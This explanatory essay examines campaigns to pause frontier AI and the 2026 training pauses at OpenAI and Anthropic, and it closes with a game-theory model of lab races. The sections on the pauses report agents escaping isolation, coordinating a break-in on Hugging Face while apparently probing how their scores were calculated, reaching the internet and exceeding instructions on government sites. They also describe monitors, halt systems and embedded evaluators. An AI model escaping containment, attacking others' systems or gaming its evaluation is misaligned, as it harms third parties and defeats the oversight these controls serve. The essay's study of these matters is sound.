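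In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM left the face-recognition business and Amazon barred police from using its program, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft then promised not to sell its face-recognition software to police until a federal law governed the technology. Amazon did not explain its decision. The protests are the most likely reason for the timing, but the audits had given the companies a respectable technical reason for a decision they might otherwise have had to defend as political.

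Amazon gave up very little by banning police use of Rekognition, its face recognition technology, for a year. *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020) quotes Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who had found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, one of which had already decided against it. Most police forces bought from less famous companies, such as NEC and Idemia, which had no popular brand to protect and could keep selling.

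Amazon extended its ban on police use of Rekognition indefinitely in May 2021, which the ACLU (2021) welcomed. But in January 2024 a government inventory listed the FBI as a Rekognition user, according to Computer Weekly. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* reports that critics now doubt whether such bans can be enforced. Amazon had written the two-paragraph promise itself, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether the FBI counted as police.

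### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

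No lab paused. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter gave no way to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, so a lab that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself which models the pause covered. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which shows how a company can appear to comply with a request by describing what it had already planned. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

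Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were caught in a "race to the bottom." His organization, the Future of Life Institute, judged the letter by its effect on politics instead. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists events from the six months after the letter, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. The letter was not responsible for all of these, since ChatGPT had appeared four months before it and GPT-4 a week before, and the European law had been in preparation since 2021.

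The letter may have had more effect on what insiders were willing to say. In May 2023, two months after ignoring its request to stop, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They thereby endorsed the main reason for the request, but the statement did not commit them to any action.

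By October 2025 the institute had given up asking the labs and was appealing to governments instead. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms the best human minds. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in." *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signers the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also names Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am, and notes that Silicon Valley had not heeded the earlier letter.

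By the Future of Life Institute's count, the statement had 15,000 signatures on its first day and 134,015 by June 2026, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. No major government has adopted the prohibition. Politicians can see from the signatures that opposing superintelligence is respectable on both the left and the right, which may matter more than how many people signed.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and marches

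In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to stop racing to build AGI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs did the same. Trazzi ended his strike first, for health reasons, and Reichstadter's lasted about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands.

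Trazzi asked for a conditional commitment, which a lab could make without falling behind anyone. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed, and he said he thought so. In March, Trazzi organized a march called Stop the AI Race to make the same demand at the offices of several labs in San Francisco. Three months later, Anthropic itself proposed a verified joint slowdown or pause.

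The protesters should not get credit for this, because researchers had discussed conditional pauses for years and Anthropic had its own reasons to propose one. But executives moved toward the modest demand, at least in words, and none moved toward Reichstadter's. Protests can also draw journalists' attention to a question, and journalists are more likely than protesters to get an executive to answer it.

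Stop AI prefers blockades. In October 2024 its members planned to sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office, return each time the police released them, and argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. If a jury accepted this "necessity defense," they hoped to block the gates lawfully. Police arrested several members over this and later blockades. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theater, which brought the group more attention than the blockades had.

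The blockades could not have delayed OpenAI much, because its employees can work elsewhere and its models are trained in data centers far from the office. Blocking the office mostly keeps people from their desks, unlike blocking a coal terminal, which stops some coal from being shipped. The value of such a protest therefore depends almost entirely on who hears about it and what they conclude.

### The statement against Anthropic

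On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." They say the company warns that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, yet races to build them first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center said in its announcement that Anthropic had dropped its safety policy's unilateral pause commitments in February and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

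The signers include people with opposing views on AI. Nate Soares thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all saw danger in a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world.

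That breadth helps the statement get attention but makes it poorly suited to changing what Anthropic does. If the company asked the signers what they wanted, Soares would ask it to stop and Verdon presumably would not. The signers urge everyone else to reject what they call Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they make no demand that the company could meet. Several signers also run AI businesses, which gives Anthropic an easy reply.

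The statement had no visible effect on investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and that the statement had over 1,000 signers by November 24. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. He did not attribute it to critics, and a decision of that size had probably been under discussion for longer. The statement is more likely to influence recruits than investors, since many people join Anthropic because they believe it is the careful lab. A drop in applications would not show up for months, and only the company would see it.

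The center singled out Anthropic, the lab that accepts the most outside scrutiny, which may puzzle some people who worry about AI. The signers say they chose it because it is the only one of the racing companies that markets itself as safe. That reason has some merit, since a promise means little if nobody objects when a company weakens it. But rivals could also learn that a company attracts less criticism if it says little about safety. Gender Shades avoided this problem by applying one test to several companies and publishing everyone's score.

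### Lawsuits

Two lawsuits in November 2026 sought to have a court, rather than the labs, decide whether AI projects should be halted or changed. On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

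Both cases rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under it have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits therefore say that they had to divert staff and funds from other work to deal with harms the models could cause. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued an insurer, so the argument is plausible.

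The nonprofits then have to show that building frontier models is illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and self-improving AI. No statute forbids either by name. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) instead describes the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and a series of later incidents in which AI models acted without human direction. It also uses executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly." Using these warnings is effective, but some of the companies' lawyers will advise their clients to stop giving such estimates in public.

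Bonta's case is narrower and looks much stronger. It concerns one company and one incident with an identifiable victim, and a state attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the July attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that the company had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control. He calls the result a public nuisance, which in law is a condition that harms the community at large and that a court can order the responsible party to remove.

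If Bonta wins, OpenAI will probably have to pay penalties and test its models more safely. Courts are used to ordering changes like these. The nonprofits want something close to a halt for a whole industry, and a judge would need unusual confidence to grant that while Congress is debating the same question. No court had ruled on either case by mid-November.

Even a strong lawsuit may be slow. California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, partly for public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019. An AI lab releases several generations of models in a fraction of that time. But a suit can have effects long before a verdict, because the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Managers who expect that a lawyer may one day obtain an engineer's safety warning have a reason to answer it.

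Companies can also use legal powers against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, as part of its legal fight with Musk, saying it wanted to know who was funding them. Whatever the motive, a small group that has to hire a lawyer to respond has less money for its campaign.

### Cooperation and confrontation

Campaigners have argued for years about whether to work with the labs or against them. Groups that cooperate get meetings, data and sometimes a chance to test a model before its release, all of which they could lose by calling the company reckless. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees "a real risk" of people in AI safety being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.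 Groups that confront the labs have no such access to lose, but their allies worry that one group's behavior may discredit everybody who shares its cause.

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI, but there is good research on other causes. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments in which people read about moderate and radical factions of the animal-rights and climate movements. When the radical faction used extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, participants thought the moderate faction more reasonable and supported it more. Extreme goals without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

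Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. The change was small, and the researchers had no comparison group, so they could not rule out other causes.

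Radical tactics usually reduce support for the radicals themselves. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that people identified less with a movement, and supported it less, when its members blocked highways or damaged property. These results are compatible, because a blockade can make Stop AI unpopular while making a group that asks for outside testing look sensible, provided the public can tell the two groups apart.

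When Stop AI announced its 2024 blockade, it put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 percent. Sympathetic readers complained that natural allies would have to spend their time disagreeing with this claim. The 2022 experiments lend their complaint some support, since they suggest that moderates benefit from extreme tactics but not from extreme claims.

Violent protest can backfire. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, found that peaceful American protests in the 1960s moved white voters toward the Democrats, who were more sympathetic to civil rights, while violent ones moved them toward the Republicans. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat by a man formerly associated with Stop AI, which is committed to nonviolence and disavowed him. By April 2026 somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane,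 OpenAI's chief of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers," a label that covers peaceful researchers as well as the attacker. Moderates stop benefiting from the contrast with violent radicals when opponents persuade people that the two groups are the same.

All this research concerns the opinions of ordinary people. An executive weighs other things, such as what a delay would cost and whether the critics will still be unhappy after a concession. The procedure behind Gender Shades suggests that a campaigner can combine cooperation with pressure. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies private notice and a date, then publicly named them. IBM had a reason to act before publication because the researchers were plainly going to publish whether it cooperated or not.

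### Public opinion and the conduct of labs

Campaigns have done much better with the public than with the labs. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew about 8,000 views in total for videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. It also paid established YouTube creators to cover the subject, and two of their videos drew 1.6 million and 1.8 million views. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction, the danger the campaigners have in mind, last among its worries about AI, after jobs and human relationships.

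Messages that attract the public can also put off the people who build AI. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research, and the video reached 10 million views. The machine-learning researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed disliked this emphasis on fear. A campaign aimed at voters may therefore make it harder to talk with lab scientists afterwards.

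Public concern influences a lab only through somebody the lab depends on. Amazon was quick to ban police from using its face recognition software because it sells to millions of households and had little police business to lose. Frontier labs earn much of their money from other companies, which care about price and performance, so a boycott would have to include corporate customers to hurt. Appealing to legislators is more promising. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to federal agencies, and San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition a year before Amazon acted.

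No campaign against frontier AI has produced a documented change in a lab's plans comparable to IBM's new version in 2018, partly because the effects are hard to measure. Campaigners usually address all the leading labs at once, which leaves no leading lab outside the campaign to compare them with, and the same incidents and rumors influence all the labs. A campaign that asked several labs to publish something by a fixed date, such as the results of a particular safety test, could at least record which ones complied. Labs might also respond because this is a much smaller request than a pause.

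## The pauses of 2026 and what led to them

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted training more than once and held back new models. Every stop was partial and meant to be temporary. Neither company said a campaign had persuaded it, though OpenAI credited its own researchers with one decision.

In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI still treated a pause as something for later. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone," must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. About two months later, OpenAI was unilaterally pausing some of its training.

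The table lists the main pauses. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| When | Lab | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or might reach the internet | A break-in by its own agents |
| Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in, and a new model's hacking ability |
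| Several weeks, disclosed September 1 | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Unauthorized actions by its own agents |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| From September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |
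| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standards for security and alignment |

### The July incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. After its own investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also reported that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test calculated their scores.

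OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company learned only because of the break-in that its models had been able to communicate this way for months.

OpenAI first stopped every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining work case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 18 that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned run remained on hold until smaller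 ones gave more evidence that the model would behave well.

The break-in was one of two reasons for this. The other was Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI said had played no part in the break-in. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, as defined in its Preparedness Framework, its written rules for models that may be dangerous. Those rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

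Days later, Senator Bernie Sanders invoked such rules in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He reminded them that each company had promised in writing to pause or stop if its models became too dangerous to manage. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" at the critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders told the three executives that the moment had come and asked them to pause AI development.

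OpenAI kept its promise in a narrower sense than Sanders wanted. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The promise had therefore slowed the schedule and changed the release. A promise to stop until safeguards exist will often end this way, because the company that made the promise also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

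OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said the stricter security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

### Anthropic's summer pause

After the break-in, Anthropic and Meta conducted internal reviews and, according to Sanders's letter, reported that their models had also escaped control. Anthropic had previously argued that it did not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. It now suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

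Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. That gives people who miss their normal work a reason to finish the safety work quickly, but also to declare it finished too soon.

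Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By then, most of the reinforcement learning had restarted, but some high-risk training was still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring that OpenAI had extended after July detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a mechanism for halting the model had failed.

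In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If that rule applied here, the teams missed the limit by about two hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, investigated, and added two independent layers of protection.

The public first heard of this pause on September 25, five days after it began, according to OpenAI's dates. Hours before the news came out, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead places the decision to stop training after that disclosure, which makes it look like a response to embarrassing news. The company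 said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

On September 28 OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems work, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A persistent agent is more useful to a customer, but it may also keep trying when it meets a deliberate barrier.

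### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. In his September 2026 essay, he recalls always coming back to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Amodei writes that studying them to learn how to align dangerous AI would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

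Amodei's argument about 2023 applies to only one use of the time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, listed what he would like to do if AI developed more slowly, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Some of it, such as investigating how individual models have misbehaved, needs capable models. But Thomas also wanted a well-funded group of independent auditors, ways to govern superintelligence and better defenses against biological attacks, and people could have worked on all of these during a pause in 2023. Amodei himself counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now. His argument is stronger for alignment research, since nobody could have studied how a thousand agents conspire before such agents existed.

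Two developments convinced Amodei to slow down. The first is that AI has been improving far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. He thinks that, left unchecked, it could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the July break-in. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urges every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

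The two reasons depend on each other. If AI were improving slowly, a lab could treat a harmless break-in as an early warning and fix the problem long before a dangerous break-in became possible. Faster progress leaves less time for the fix. The figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's guess, though he has access to unreleased models that most of his critics can't see.

Amodei's change of mind was also smaller than it may sound. Anthropic had wanted the option of a pause since June, and by September he wanted to start using the time a slower pace would give. Skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory. Amodei was already worried, so he is a poor test of whether they were right. OpenAI is a somewhat better test, because in June it had emphasized that private companies should not settle these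 rules alone, and by August it was restricting itself.

He still rejects stopping altogether, partly because of the cures that would be lost and the competition from authoritarian rivals. He has also said publicly that the trillions of dollars of capital involved make even slight restraint difficult. He believes careful developers can make AI safe.

Mowshowitz calls this last belief the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Both sides can cite the July incident. Better isolation might well have prevented it, and a lab can build that in weeks, but isolation would not have changed the agents' willingness to attack a stranger's computers. If researchers still have to discover how to remove that willingness in far more capable models,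 a few weeks of careful engineering may not reduce the main danger.

### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, unlike the earlier stops, did not follow an incident. The company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard, which included better protection of their weights against theft.

Amodei announced other measures too. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also moved researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post described the number moved as significant.

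As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presents the wait as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime, but a fixed wait becomes more restrictive as models arrive faster. It takes up 15 percent of the time between models if they come every three months, and nearly half if they come every month. Anthropic may then find the rule much harder to keep.

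### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. He wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

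Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Transluce had recently reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into an Education Department website, so OpenAI did not choose only friendly assessors.

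But he points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. An assessor limited to an agreed scope may never see a training run that is going wrong. Redactions matter too, because the facts that would most alarm an outsider, such as how much AI is speeding up a lab's research, may also interest a competitor.

The sequence is unusually good evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top," since Altman made his promise in direct response to a rival's. But OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated similar steps across the industry, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example may therefore have led to Altman's promise, but the government may have had more to do with what OpenAI actually did, which was less than he had promised.

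### OpenAI's new reviews and halt system

On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

While a model is still in research, OpenAI does not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they do, and regularly has its strongest models try to break through these barriers. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this as a large increase in danger, and the company then depends more on the model's own good behavior.

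These reviews could make persuasion inside OpenAI easier, because people who want to continue a project now have to supply the evidence, as in the plan for a centralized AGI project. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued in September that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal.

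OpenAI still judges its own evidence. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if people disagree, the same internal group decides.

The company also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop too. In September, people at OpenAI knew about the problem for more than two hours before the work stopped, and a faster switch would not have shortened any time they spent deciding.

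If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, so nobody has to persuade a manager to end an expensive run. The argument takes place beforehand, when staff choose what will trigger a stop, and it is probably easier to win then because no particular project is at stake.

### Would the labs have paused anyway?

OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped some of its research in July even without pressure from employees, campaigners or regulators. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, which Sanders called a clear violation of federal law, and they might have done it again. A company could decide to stop on the advice of its lawyers and security staff alone.

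This is harder to say of the two-week pause and the slowdown of Astra. By August, hundreds of OpenAI's employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and the company may have wanted to reassure them. Astra also slowed down because of a written rule. Anthropic's example and outside requests had encouraged labs to adopt rules of this kind from 2023, so people who had no visible influence on OpenAI in August 2026 may have influenced it three years earlier.

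Anthropic carried out most of its summer pause before telling the public, so it probably did not pause for publicity. Its decision to disclose the pause, however, may have been influenced by OpenAI, which had disclosed its own two weeks earlier. Without OpenAI's incident, Anthropic might not have searched its records so soon, and it would then have had less reason to pause.

The September 20 incident explains why OpenAI stopped the run involved, but it explains less well why the company stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for 11 days. By then, its leaders had prepared people for such a step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in *An Alien Mind* that the company would hold back from further scaling on its own if necessary. Altman had told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui connects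 Altman's remarks with resignations, former researchers' public warnings and the summer's security disclosures. Employees may therefore have made a broad pause easier to choose, but no published evidence shows what OpenAI would have done without them.

The evidence that employees caused a pause is strongest for the postponed release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns. If the researchers had kept quiet, the company would probably have released the model on schedule. But it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a release that went wrong would have been especially awkward, so it had more reason than usual to listen to them.

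Some of these decisions also made commercial sense. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, and a pause in training can free some of it for customers. Nobody has shown that it used the pause this way, and delaying its own research would have been a large sacrifice for the extra capacity. Anthropic has a business interest in protecting its weights, since a thief who copied them would get a product that cost a great deal to develop. Neither motive makes the precautions less useful for safety, but both suggest that campaigners will succeed more often with requests that also protect the company's property.

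One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic's November delay might be a sham, because the company could have just finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose such a trick and that Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust for little gain. The delay may also have had a political motive. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the legislation he was proposing, and control of Congress was about to change. But he had argued for slowing down in September, before the election and before Anthropic listed its shares, so he did not adopt the view to suit either event.

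The cause of the November delay is the hardest for outsiders to determine. No incident explains it, and Amodei said only that the decision was recent. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had faced anxious staff, hostile campaigners, a lawsuit and the prospect of new laws, any or none of which may have influenced the decision. The date of the decision and a record of what Anthropic's computers did during the six weeks would help identify the cause. METR's staff inside the company may be able to see both.

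## Why willing labs keep going, and what joint pledges change

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI had already said, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 employees behind it, blames competition for the gap between such statements and what companies do. A lab's leaders can sincerely want everyone to pause and still have good reason to continue.

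### Two labs that would both rather pause

Suppose two equally capable labs must each choose whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, including its profits and the safety of the world.

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 3 | 2 |

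Both labs do best if both pause. A lab that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses its position and the danger remains. If *p* is the probability that the other lab pauses, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. Two labs that each think the other 60 percent likely to pause will both continue, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

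More rivals make this harder. If a lab has five rivals and its pause is useful only if all of them join, the chance that all five pause must exceed 2/3. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 92 percent likely to pause, because 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly 2/3.

Suppose the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the lab expects to capture an enormous market while its competitor is idle. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing for any *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

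Arguments about danger change the payoffs. Leaders who become convinced that a race will probably end badly might value continuing together at 1 and continuing alone at 2. They would pause if they thought a single rival had more than a 1/3 chance of pausing, or if they thought each of five rivals had more than about an 80 percent chance. An inspector who verifies that a rival has stopped raises the probability *p* without changing anyone's opinion of AI. But if continuing alone is worth 5, a lab making this choice once would welcome the inspector's news as a chance to get ahead.

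Unlike the labs in the example, real labs differ in size, can pause some of their work, and can watch one another and change course. The payoffs count people outside the labs only as far as the labs care about them. The assumption that rivals decide independently may matter most. If one law would stop all five rivals at once, they act as a single rival, and the threshold falls from 92 percent back to 2/3.

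### Models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that choose how careful to be, rather than only whether to pause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each team has a capability, meaning how quickly it could develop AI that transforms society if it took no precautions. Precautions slow a team down but make disaster less likely if it wins. A losing team still benefits if a rival wins safely, but the greater its "enmity" toward the winner, the less it benefits.

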